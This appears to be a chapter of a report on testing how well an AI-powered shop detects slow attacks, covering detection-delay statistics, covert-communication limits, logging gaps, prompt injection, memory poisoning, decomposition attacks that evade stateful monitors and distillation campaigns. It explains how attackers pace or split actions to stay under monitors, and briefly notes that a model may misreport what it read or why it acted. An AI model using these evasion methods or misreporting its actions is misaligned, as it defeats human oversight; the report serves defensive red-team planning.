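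The table gives average delays in days for λ = 100, with about one false alarm a year for each detector. The testers spread their actions evenly.

| Test actions a day | 14-an-hour threshold | CUSUM tuned to 20 a day | CUSUM tuned to the actual pace | Test actions in that time | Simple formula, ln γ / K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 56 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 138 | 11 | 8.5 | 85 | 12 |
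| 5 | 219 | 46 | 24 | 118 | 48 |
| 2 | 294 | 149 | 73 | 146 | 297 |
| 1 | 324 | 231 | 137 | 137 | 1,184 |

Slowing down still helps the testers, but less than the simple formula suggests. Halving the pace from 20 to 10 actions a day triples the delay before the alarm, but halving it from two to one less than doubles it. The testers complete the most actions before the alarm, about 147, at a pace of about 1.7 a day. Below that pace, the extra delay doesn't make up for completing fewer actions each day.

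The fourth column describes an ideal detector, tuned in advance to the testers' pace. Real defenders have to guess that pace. If a detector is tuned to 20 extra requests a day, its score falls on a typical day with 102 requests, so it raises an alarm only after a chance run of busy days and takes twice as long as the ideal detector. The shop could run several CUSUM scores tuned to different paces, but each adds false alarms unless the shop raises the thresholds.

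An alarm also does not show which requests came from the testers. After 73 days at two test requests a day, an analyst would have to search about 7,450 refund requests to find the testers' 146. Detection is complete only when someone correctly connects an alert with the test, so it may take much longer than the table suggests.

### The square-root law

Communication theorists have studied the closely related problem of how much a sender can transmit without a watcher noticing any transmission. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved that on a noisy radio channel the length of the hidden message can grow only with the square root of the number of times the sender uses the channel. If the sender tries to transmit more, either the watcher detects the signal or the receiver can no longer read it reliably.

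*Covert Communications on Poisson Packet Channels* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2016) extends this square-root law to events in time, which makes it relevant to the shop. In its model, a legitimate sender transmits data packets at random, at an average rate λ, and a hidden sender slips in extra ones. The watcher sees when packets pass but not what they contain. Over a period T, the hidden sender can add a number of packets proportional to √(λT) without being detected. If the number grows faster than √(λT), the watcher can detect the extra packets by comparing the total packet count with a threshold.

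Soltani and colleagues measure secrecy by adding the watcher's probability of a false alarm to the probability of missing a real transmission. A sum of 1 means the watcher does no better than guessing. At 100 normal events a day, their result guarantees a sum of at least 0.9 for about 13 added events in 12 weeks, or about 27 in a year. The guarantee therefore covers only about twice as many added events over a period more than four times as long.

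The sequential version follows the same pattern. Ramtin and colleagues define the damage as the size of the drift multiplied by the average delay, and find that its maximum grows with √γ. In the shop, this damage is proportional to the number of test actions before the alarm. If the blue team accepted one false alarm every four years instead of one a year, the maximum of 147 would about double. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), the same three researchers extend the analysis to separate observations, such as daily totals, for which there are generally no exact formulas. They call an attacker covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms. Such an attacker knows how strict the detector is and slows down accordingly, which Lorden's formula does not allow for.

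If a red team works slowly enough, even the best count-based detector performs little better than chance, so the red team learns nothing about the blue team's skill by going undetected.

The law assumes that the watcher knows what normal activity looks like. Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, note that the law may not hold when the watcher is unsure how the noise is distributed. Huang and colleagues list other exceptions, including a watcher who doesn't know when the transmission might start and a third party who jams the channel. In such cases, a sender may be able to transmit hidden information at a constant rate instead of one that shrinks over time.

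### Bursty traffic and drifting baselines

Requests to language models often break the Poisson assumption. *ServeGen* (2025), an analysis of production traffic, found that short-term arrivals were often burstier than a Poisson process allows and that burstiness changed over time, though one workload stayed free of bursts for a whole day. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.48 billion requests to a commercial marketplace for AI models over four months. In every group of models, the busiest 5 per cent of seconds carried at least about 9.5 per cent of the hourly traffic, and for some groups the share reached 15 to 18 per cent at certain hours.

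Bursts weaken a detector because they increase the ordinary variation. *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity* (Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay, 2012) compares CUSUM with other detectors for a baseline whose variance is a fixed multiple of its mean. If that multiple were four at the shop, the standard deviation would be 20 instead of 10, and an attack at any pace would be as hard to detect as one at half that pace is now. The ideal detector would need 8.5 days instead of 2.8 to detect 20 extra requests a day, and 137 days instead of 73 to detect two.

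Those delays assume that the shop has measured the extra variation and raised its threshold to match. If it wrongly treated the counts as Poisson, a CUSUM detector tuned to 20 a day would raise a false alarm every week or so instead of once a year. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) gives a real example from quality control, where one might easily have assumed that particle counts were Poisson. All the control charts built on that assumption raised several alarms. A blue team that gets frequent false alarms may start to ignore them, and a test would then measure the team's fatigue as well as its detector.

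A baseline can also drift over months. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to one hosting platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Daily volume rose through the middle of 2025, peaked in late summer and autumn, and then declined. Requests also shifted towards longer inputs and shorter outputs, so a baseline for message size would have gone out of date too. Traffic was heaviest on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC), whereas Zhang and colleagues found no pronounced daily cycle in request volume on their platform, which they attribute to its worldwide customers. The shop therefore has to measure its own pattern, since its refund requests may behave quite differently from either platform's total traffic. Most published measurements of burstiness also cover seconds or minutes, while refund fraud may last for months.

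If the shop grows by 5 per cent, the average rises as much as it would from five test actions a day. Recalculating the baseline regularly would adjust for growth, but it would also let a slow attack become part of the baseline. If the shop compares each day with the previous four weeks, then after four weeks of testing the comparison period contains as many test actions per day as the day under review. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) re-estimates the arrival rate at regular intervals to follow daily cycles and decide how much computing capacity a service needs. That works well for capacity, where it makes no difference who sent the requests.

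The shop could compare refunds with the number of orders, which would remove much of the effect of ordinary growth. It could also take the baseline from a period it has checked for intrusions, and update it only after another check. Neither method gives the shop the clean, known baseline that the formulas assume, so the delays in the table are closer to a best case for the defenders than to a forecast.

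### Log retention and the choice of pace

CUSUM has to store only its latest score, so it can detect a slow attack even if the shop deletes the underlying logs. But investigators need those logs. If the shop keeps them for 30 days and the alarm comes on day 73, investigators can find only the last 60 of the 146 test actions. The deleted logs include the first actions, which would probably show how the testers got in.

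Keeping logs for the average delay is not enough either, because individual delays vary widely. At two test actions a day, even with the ideal detector, about one intrusion in ten would run for more than 138 days before the alarm. To preserve the beginning of the other nine, the shop would need to keep its logs for nearly 20 weeks, plus the time its analysts need to respond.

Before a test, the control team can use the same calculation to choose paces that will give an informative result. It needs the baseline and its variation over several earlier weeks, the detector's settings and the planned length of the test. It should then write down the expected delay for each pace. With the European minimum of 12 weeks, the shop might reason as follows:

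- **Twenty a day.** A working CUSUM detector should raise an alarm within the first week or two. If none comes, something is wrong: the detector may lack data, the threshold may be too high, or nobody may be reading the alerts.
- **Five a day.** The ideal detector takes 24 days on average and one tuned to 20 a day takes 46, so the delay shows something about how well the shop has tuned its detector. A single test gives only a rough indication.
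- **Two a day.** The ideal detector would still miss about three tests in ten, and one tuned to 20 a day would miss more than half. Silence would therefore be weak evidence of a fault.

An alarm during the slowest test is also ambiguous, because the ideal detector for two a day would go off in about 15 per cent of 12-week periods with no attack under way. The control team needs to check whether the alarm led anyone to the testers' actions before counting it as a detection. For even slower paces, the shop can add simulated events to old records and run the detector on those, although this doesn't test the analysts who would have to act on an alarm.

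The size of the testers' goal matters as much as their pace. At every pace in the table, the testers complete more than 50 actions on average before CUSUM raises an alarm. If they need only 30 refunds, they will probably finish before the alarm even at 20 a day. We therefore learn little about slow attacks from a test with such a small goal, even if the testers work slowly. Huang and colleagues use the same idea in their definition of covert communication, which counts as successful if it ends before the watcher notices.

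### When one action is enough

These calculations all concern actions that look normal on their own and become suspicious only in quantity, but some actions are suspicious the first time. Suppose the support agent requests a refund to a bank account that belongs to no customer, which happens in honest use about once in ten years. The shop can raise an alarm on every such request and still stay well below one false alarm a year. It will catch testers on their first such request whether they make one a day or one a month, so slowing down only delays detection.

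Soltani and colleagues make the same distinction in their second model, where the watcher can check who sent each packet. The hidden sender then cannot add any packets, however slowly, but can still delay the legitimate packets and hide a message in their timing. Checking each event therefore closes one channel but leaves others open.

In Irregular's simulations, a connection to an outside address was distinctive in the same way, and a rule that flagged it would have needed no baseline. Such a rule works only if the system records the telling detail, such as the destination account, and someone has thought of the rule in advance. If the blue team catches the testers on day five because of an odd bank account, the shop learns that this rule works, but not whether its analysts would have noticed two extra refunds a day. The testers' plan should therefore list the distinctive actions separately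 from those that only a count could reveal, and schedule them so that an early discovery does not end the slower measurement. Splitting the work among many accounts makes detection harder, because no single account contains all the evidence and the defenders must combine it.

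## What each part of an AI system records

The shop's logs may or may not show which bank account received a refund. That depends on which part of the AI stack handles the refund, and often on a setting a developer chose for cost or privacy reasons long before anyone planned a test.

A channel is a route by which a test action reaches the system. A customer's chat message uses one channel, and a document that the agent will read next month uses another. Before using a channel, the testers and the control team need to know what it records, who holds the record, how long they keep it and who would act on it. At the kitchen-appliance shop, the answers might look like this:

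| Channel | Typical record | Who holds it | Who would act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model interface | Prompts, replies, refusals, classifier flags, token counts | The shop's developers and the model provider | The provider's misuse team, or a developer who happens to look |
| Documents and web pages | Uploads, indexing jobs, searches, pages fetched | Helpdesk and document-store staff | Often nobody with a security job |
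| Tools and memory | Tool calls and their contents, notes written and read | The shop's developers; the payment and email companies | Fraud analysts and accountants |
| Training pipeline, model registry, weight storage | Training runs, model versions, files read and written | Machine-learning engineers and the cloud company | Security analysts, if the logs reach them |
| Identity and cloud systems | Sign-ins, access tokens, network connections | The IT department and the cloud company | Security analysts |

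Retention periods vary. NHIMG, a website about the security of machine accounts, notes that no universal standard sets how much of an AI system's decision context an organisation must keep, and that current guidance suggests deciding by risk level. The shop could easily have seven years of payment records but only 30 days of agent logs, and not know what its model provider keeps.

Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends collecting the records in one central workspace because each Microsoft AI platform has its own logging mechanism. Without such a workspace, an analyst has to know that a log exists before she can ask for it.

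### The model interface

The simplest attack through this channel is direct prompt injection, in which a user types a message meant to make the model ignore part of its instructions. For example, a customer might tell the shop's agent that it is in training mode and must approve every refund. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue labels prompt injection "realized", which means it has appeared in real-world attacks, according to *LLM Prompt Injection*, insidejob's copy of the entry.

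OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common names and formats for telemetry. Under the April 2026 text of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, each call to a model produces a span, a timed record of one operation. The span must name the operation and the provider. It should also include the model, the number of tokens in the prompt and the reply, and the reason the model stopped. By default, it does not include the prompt, the reply or the developers' instructions, which are opt-in.

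By default, the shop would know that a call used 900 input tokens and 80 output tokens, but not that the customer had mentioned a training mode. Token counts still reveal some attacks. If replies normally take 80 tokens, one of 4,000 may mean that the agent repeated its instructions or copied out a document. But if a customer gets an undeserved refund with a short message, the counts look normal.

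Refusals are also hard to count. The listed fields for a model call don't include one for a refusal or for a classifier flag, the warning a separate model issues when it classifies a message as harmful. A refusal ends like any other reply, so its stop reason is generally the same as for a helpful answer. The shop has to save the replies and search them, or ask the provider for its flags. A run of refusals is often the best evidence that someone is probing the agent. If only the provider can see the refusals, the shop's analysts can't be judged on whether they report them.

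Research prototypes usually record more. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies and compared 16 approaches to logging. They found that most of the approaches keep inputs, results and figures such as run times. A control team that assumes the shop's logs are as detailed as those in published research will probably expect too much of its analysts.

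### Documents and web pages

An attacker can also leave text where the model will read it later. The July edition of MITRE ATLAS's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026) calls one version of this "prompt infiltration via public-facing application". The text may arrive in an email, a shared document, a support ticket or an image such as a scanned invoice. MITRE labels the technique "demonstrated", meaning it has worked in research or controlled settings.

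At the shop, the helpdesk should log the email's arrival, and the indexing job should log that it added the email to the documents the agent can search. When the agent runs a search, the OpenTelemetry record can include the query and the documents found, but both are opt-in. For each document, the record needs only an identifier and a relevance score.

A document's identifier is a weak record of what the agent read, because the document can change. Investigators may learn that the agent read document 456 in April without knowing what it contained at the time. The problem is worse for web pages, which the shop doesn't control.

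*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends recording a source label and a hash for every piece of text that enters the model's context. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if the text changes. The shop can use the hash to check that a saved copy of a page matches what the agent read, but it can't recreate a lost page from the hash, so it needs to save the copy too.

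The software that fetches the text has to attach the source label itself. Otherwise an attacker can write "official returns policy" at the top of an email, and a checker may treat the email as the policy. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.

Defenders have little ready-made guidance on what to monitor. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, links attacks to the digital objects they affect, but its entry for planted prompts, *Indirect*, does not list any objects yet.

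### Agent tools and stored memory

An attacker who has influenced the model may use tools the agent is allowed to use to get data out, by having it put confidential information into an email, a document or a customer record. MITRE ATLAS labels this technique "realized". The log would show the shop's agent sending an email, which it does hundreds of times a day.

An analyst needs the email's recipient and text to recognise the attack. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call, but makes the arguments and the result opt-in. The default record therefore shows that an email was sent, but not to whom or what it said. The email company may have those details, but the shop can match the two records only if they share an identifier or a precise time.

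Wang and colleagues found that fewer logging approaches record an agent's permissions or reasoning than its inputs and results. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that replayed existing agent records through an automated rule checker. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Nobody could tell from such a record whether a clerk had approved a large refund before or after the agent paid it.

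*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) surveyed studies of agents that trade in financial markets and found none that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a decision. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes a framework that records an agent's activity at runtime, without changes to the agent's code, and sends the data to OpenTelemetry systems. Recorded reasoning can help investigators, but Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They want the program around the model to write the log and store it where the agent cannot modify it.

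Stored memory needs its own record because it carries an attack from one conversation into the next. Christian Schneider's *Memory poisoning in AI agents* describes MINJA, a method presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 that plants harmful records in an agent's memory through ordinary questions, without access to the memory store. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies had made 50 distinct attempts in 60 days to influence AI assistants' memories for promotional purposes, according to figures quoted by Automation Switch. The figures do not show how many attempts worked.

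The April 2026 OpenTelemetry text has no operation for writing to memory. The project has since moved the conventions to a new repository, where they are still in development, according to the vendor TrueFoundry.

A note can also lose its context when the agent merges or shortens its memories. For example, "The customer says he may keep the faulty kettle" might become "The customer may keep the faulty kettle." Shah and Kathrotia call this authority collapse, and cite tests in which it occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

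### The training pipeline, model registry and weight storage

A model registry lists an organisation's trained models and their versions. The models' weights, the numbers learned in training, are usually in cloud storage. An attacker with a data scientist's credentials may be able to copy the weights or replace them with altered ones.

Hawkins and Thompson work for X-Force Red, IBM's team of professional attackers. In January 2025, their *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* reported a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of machine-learning platforms. Later that year, Hawkins published several such rules in *Becoming the trainer*, along with attacks the team had carried out for clients. In one scenario, the attacker sends a phishing email, reaches a data scientist's workstation, finds a password in a code notebook and uses it to download a model.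 None of these steps involves a prompt, so even a complete record of the model interface would not show the theft.

Hawkins's rule for Amazon's SageMaker platform looks for one account, at one network address, that within 24 hours lists the models, opens a description, reads stored files and checks the storage's version settings. The rule for a poisoned model also requires the account to write a file. A data scientist's legitimate work can produce the same sequence, so the analyst has to know which downloads to expect.

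Like the shop's hourly refund alarm, the 24-hour window misses an attacker who spreads the steps over a longer time.

The usual gap in this channel's records comes from a log that nobody switched on. Hawkins advises users of MLflow, a widely used tool for tracking models, to start it with extra logging options. Hawkins and Thompson advise users of Google's Vertex AI to enable its data-access audit logs. If a company logs changes but not reads, it can tell who replaced a model but not who copied it. If the company rents its model, the provider holds both the weights and the logs, so the company cannot test this channel without the provider's help.

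### Identity and cloud systems

Many attacks on an AI system require only someone else's access. A program presents an access token instead of a password, and a session cookie does a similar job for a person logged in to a website. MITRE ATLAS lists the use of stolen tokens as "demonstrated", and in June 2026 MITRE added an entry for stolen cookies. Stolen cookies may give an attacker access to chat histories, an agent's control panel or a customer support system.

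Someone who steals a session cookie may not have to sign in, because the cookie's owner has already entered the password and passed any second check. The best evidence of the theft is usually a session that continues from an unfamiliar device or network address. An analyst who looks only for failed or unusual sign-ins will miss this evidence.

The log also records who owns the pass, not who used it. This also happens in honest use when an agent does all its work through one service account. The payment company's log then attributes every refund to the shop's agent, and the shop has to check its own application log to find out which customer asked for each one.

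A chat history is a poor substitute for that log because an attacker with a user's token may be able to delete or edit messages to hide what happened. MITRE also lists this technique as demonstrated.

Network logs can also be misleading, because some attackers use an outside address that the organisation already trusts. The ATLAS catalogue cites SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft described in November 2025. It received commands through an OpenAI programming interface, so its traffic resembled ordinary use of an AI service. A list of forbidden destinations would not have helped a company that used OpenAI every day, and its analysts would have needed to know which program on which machine was making the connection.

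### When the effect comes weeks later

In most attacks on ordinary software, the harmful request and its result appear close together in the logs, but a document or memory planted in an AI system can separate them by weeks. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has developed from a single manipulated input into a multistep attack that resembles malware.

Some agents refuse to use sensitive tools while the current turn of the conversation contains text from an untrusted source. MITRE ATLAS has an entry for instructions that take effect only in a later turn or after a keyword, when that protection may no longer apply. Defenders therefore need to keep the text labelled with its source for as long as the agent can act on it.

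Suppose the shop keeps its logs for 30 days. The testers plant an instruction that names only a customer account owned by the control team, so real customers should get ordinary answers.

| Date | What happens | Record | State of the record on 8 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A tester posing as a customer emails a question about limescale, with the planted instruction | Email; mail and sign-in logs | Email kept, logs deleted |
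| 4 March | An overnight job adds the email to the documents that the agent searches | Indexing log | Deleted |
| 14 April | The control team's customer asks about limescale; the agent finds the email and saves a note that this customer needs no return for a refund | Agent log; stored note | Kept |
| 6 May | The same customer asks for a refund and the agent pays it | Agent log; payment record | Kept |
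| 8 May | An accountant asks why no kettle came back | Accounts | Kept |

The accountant notices the refund within two days. She uses the payment record to trace it to the agent, and the agent's log to trace it to the note. If the note is only a line of text, she can't trace the refund any further.

Shah and Kathrotia propose that each time the system writes a note to memory, it also record who or what wrote the note, which pieces of text it came from, their hashes and labels, and whether anything verified it. Investigators could then trace the note to the conversation of 14 April, and from there to the email. The email still shows the sender's account, but the log of where he had signed in from is gone.

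Her question came 24 days after the agent saved the note and 66 days after the email arrived. She asked only about the refund, so the note and the email remain undetected until someone traces them. The email could influence the agent again in the meantime.

The shop could be missing some of these records even within the 30 days, because developers often keep only a sample of their spans to save money. If the shop kept a random tenth of its conversations, it would have a 1% chance of keeping both the 14 April and 6 May conversations.

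Experiments provide some support for a chain like this one. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites, bypassing permission checks. They also tested their own logging system on 240 multistep runs with deliberately introduced faults. The system located the causes and caught violations that ordinary logs of tool calls missed, and its simpler checks took only microseconds. The result would be more convincing if someone else had chosen the faults. No benchmark yet covers a complete chain from planted text through a shortened memory to an incomplete clean-up.

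### Keeping prompts without keeping everything

The shop needed the text of a conversation from April to trace that refund. The same log would hold customers' addresses, complaints and anything else they typed. OpenTelemetry's older *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* gives privacy as a reason to let developers turn off the capture of prompts. The newer version adds storage costs and regulation as reasons.

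OpenTelemetry lets developers record no content, put the content in the span, or store it elsewhere and put a reference in the span. The project recommends the third option for live systems with sensitive data, because an organization can then let many engineers see response times but only a few investigators read conversations. It has not yet settled on a common format for the references.

Shah and Kathrotia propose a similar division. They would keep full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store and replace fixed identifiers in the log with keyed hashes. A keyed hash turns an identifier, such as an order number, into a code that only someone with a secret key can compute. The same number always gives the same code, so an analyst can see that two entries concern the same order without learning which order it is. If no key were needed, an outsider could compute the code for every possible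 order number and find the one that matches.

Keyed hashes are of little use for whole prompts. Changing one letter changes the entire hash, so an analyst could find exact copies of a malicious message but not a reworded one. Removing personal details before storage can remove evidence. For example, deleting every bank account number would also delete the detail that would have exposed the wrong refund. If the software stored a keyed hash of each account number instead, an analyst could still match them.

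The shop can also keep different records for different periods. Shah and Kathrotia argue that a conversation must stay on file for as long as the agent keeps any memory drawn from it. Suppose the agent has 1,000 conversations a day, of which 20 leave a note in its memory. If the shop kept every conversation for the 20 weeks that a slow refund attack might require, it would store 140,000. If it kept them all for 30 days, and only those that left a note for the remaining 110, it would store 32,200. After 30 days, the shop would lose conversations in which someone probed the agent without leaving a note. It would also need a similar rule for emails and documents that the agent can still search.

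During a test, the control team can capture full text for the test accounts only, in a store that the blue team does not use. The control team then knows exactly what happened, while the blue team works with its usual logs. Switching on full prompt capture for every account would expose more customers' conversations and give the blue team more detailed logs than it normally has.

### Choosing the channels

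Testers can rule out some channels based on the attacker they are imitating. A dishonest customer can write messages and emails, but has no password for the model registry. A criminal who buys stolen credentials would probably start with the identity system, and a state that wants the model itself would look for the weights. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to estimate how valuable each AI asset is and how likely it is to be attacked before the engagement starts.

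MITRE's maturity labels can help with this choice, but they don't show how likely this shop is to face a technique. "Realized" means only that someone has used the technique in a real attack. Planting false data in a source that an agent's tool consults is labeled only "feasible", yet it may be worth testing in a shop that reads thousands of strangers' emails.

The choice also depends on what the managers want to know about detection. If they want to know whether accountants would notice a wrongful refund, it hardly matters whether the testers get it by arguing with the model or by planting an email, and the faster method leaves more time for measurement. If they want to know whether anyone would notice a planted email, the testers have to plant one and wait.

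The control team must also be able to observe the outcome. Before the test, one of its members can perform a harmless, ordinary action in each channel and check for a record of it. If there is none, the organization has found a gap in its telemetry and does not need a 12-week test to confirm it. If the record exists and the blue team later misses the attack, the control team can ask whether anyone saw the entry and how they interpreted it.

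Testers can't always tell whether their own attack worked. If they add a few misleading conversations to the training data, the next model may behave slightly differently, but it might have done so anyway. To find out, they would need to train a second model without those conversations and compare the two. Hawkins recommends testing poisoned models outside the live system. This protects customers, but the blue team may not monitor a practice system, so the exercise would test the logs but not the people who read them. Copying an old model that contains no customer data would be a better test of those people. The testers would know the copy succeeded because they would have the file, and customers' refunds don't depend on the old model.

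## Attacks divided among many sessions and accounts

Some attacks would be obvious if anyone saw all the conversations together. Suppose a rival wants the shop's confidential supplier prices, which the support agent consults to calculate partial refunds. A request for the full list would stand out in the log, but the rival could ask about a single scratched toaster without drawing attention. After 300 such conversations about different products, the rival would have much of the list.

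In what researchers call a decomposition attack, the attacker divides a harmful task into requests that look harmless and puts the answers together afterwards. Spreading the requests across sessions defeats a monitor that reads one conversation at a time, and spreading them across accounts also defeats one that keeps a history for each customer.

The evidence of an attack is in the combination of requests, so judging single requests more accurately would not solve the problem. If an honest customer might ask exactly the same question about a toaster as the rival, a rule that blocks the rival's question also blocks the customer's.

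In January 2025, a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025), he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not asked directly how to build a bomb. Plenty of people ask about ammunition speeds and fireworks laws for ordinary reasons.

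### What linking accounts gains

The delay formula for CUSUM, the running score described earlier, shows how much detection time depends on grouping the right accounts. Suppose a service has 10,000 accounts, each of which normally makes five requests a day of the kind an attacker needs. The attacker adds 20 requests a day, one from each of 20 accounts. Each detector in the table gives one false alarm a year.

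| What the detector counts | Normal requests a day | Extra requests a day | Delay, simple formula | Delay, formulas for weak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 20 accounts | 5 | 1 | 63 days | 27 days |
| The 20 accounts together | 100 | 20 | 3 days | 2.8 days |
| All 10,000 accounts together | 50,000 | 20 | 1,475 days | 149 days |

As before, the simple formula overestimates the long delays. The formulas that Ramtin and colleagues use for weak attacks give shorter delays, but in the same order.

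A single account's daily request count varies by about 2.2, so one extra request doesn't stand out. The combined count for the attacker's 20 accounts varies by about 10, so 20 extra requests are noticeable because they are twice the usual variation. The count for the whole service varies by about 224, so the same 20 requests are again too few to notice. Adding more data therefore helps only if it comes from the attacker's accounts.

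Watching every account separately also produces many false alarms. If each of 10,000 detectors gives one false alarm a year, the analysts receive about 27 a day. Reducing that to one a year for the whole service would raise the average detection delay for each account from 27 days to 118. The first of the 20 accounts would usually set off an alarm sooner than that, but the analysts would then know about only that one.

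The grouping doesn't have to be perfect. If the defenders link only ten of the 20 accounts, the delay is about 5 days. If they link all 20 but also include 180 innocent accounts, it is about 17 days. Defenders can therefore use a rough grouping to start an investigation, but it would be a poor reason to suspend all 200 accounts, since most of them are innocent.

### Monitors that remember earlier requests

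Requests are easiest to link when they all come from one account. A stateful monitor keeps information from a user's earlier requests and uses it to judge later ones. To test such monitors, Brown and colleagues needed questions that safety-trained models refuse and weaker models can't answer. They had a model write 4,800 candidates and discarded most of them, keeping 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity.

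GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3 per cent of the biology questions when asked directly. When a weaker model divided each question into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's replies, 50.6 per cent of the answers were correct. The questions were multiple choice, so some of those correct answers were probably guesses.

Brown and colleagues measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard, a small model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of divided tasks. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 on jailbreak prompts and 0.76 on the parts of divided tasks.

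The stateful version kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, from histories of 10 to 400 prompts, and had a model assess them together. With the larger Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so storing the prompts helped little without a model that could interpret them. This required one extra model call per request and a small amount of storage. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the latest ones, because ordinary questions soon displace suspicious prompts from a list of recent ones. False positives still rose sharply when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

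The shop cannot work out from an AUC how many alarms to expect. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) report detection at a fixed limit on false positives. They built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and tried 17 monitor configurations. With at most 10 per cent of harmless transcripts flagged, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78 per cent of the divided tasks, and one that saw the whole conversation caught 96 per cent.

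The single-message monitor did fairly well because it watched the agent's actions, and the agent eventually had to do something plainly harmful, such as emailing stolen passwords. When the attacker finishes the task by combining the answers on their own, the agent never has to take such a step.

Ten per cent is also a high limit for false alarms. If the shop's agent has 1,000 conversations a day, it allows 100 false alarms a day. The full-history monitor takes a lot of computation because it rereads the whole conversation so far whenever a message arrives. In a conversation of 70 messages, it reads 2,485 messages in total.

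Pramod and colleagues also scored the monitors on timing, counting a success only if the first alarm came after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the agent completed the task. By that standard, the full-history monitor succeeded in 17 per cent of the divided tasks and the best monitor in about 50 per cent. Most failures were early alarms, often about preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. A control team should therefore decide before a test whether an alert that comes before any harmful action counts as a detection.

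A monitor built for divided tasks may be useless against other attacks. The same full-history monitor had an AUC of 0.52 on instructions planted in the agent's tools. When the researchers changed its prompt to ask about the agent's current action, its AUC rose to 0.985 on those attacks and barely fell on divided tasks. One model wrote all the transcripts, so these figures may not hold for real customers.

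Giving a monitor a longer history is not always enough either. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, and the only one that caught it tracked suspicion as it accumulated.

### Distillation campaigns

These monitors all depend on linking requests to one user or one conversation. Distillation campaigns try to prevent this on a very large scale by spreading requests across many accounts. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor who distils someone else's model needs so many outputs that requesting them all from a single account would be conspicuous.

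In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of dividing such attacks among many accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic linked or attributed the accounts |
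|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for other answers | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, coordination of tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timings that fitted its public product plans |

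An example Anthropic gives, close to the prompts it saw, asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any office might send such a prompt, but variations of this one arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

Attribution relied mainly on metadata, though the timing and repetition of requests also helped. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Accounts are easier to link when they change their behavior at the same time.

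Anthropic competes with these companies, and its report gives no false-positive rate. Anthropic also cannot count the campaigns it failed to notice. The report is good evidence that a provider can link thousands of accounts, but not good evidence of how often providers succeed in doing so.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI widened the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory that also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies describe billions of tokens taken from US models since at least late 2024, through requests spread over several providers and resellers so that no single company would see the whole campaign. They recommend improving detection, subtly altering answers to suspected distillers, and comparing activity across providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

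The pooling example shows why comparison would help. If the 20 accounts were divided equally among four similar providers, each could link at most five of them. The average delay at each provider would be 8.5 days, compared with 2.8 if the providers combined their counts.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that US companies use too, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The foreign ministry also rejected the advisory (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

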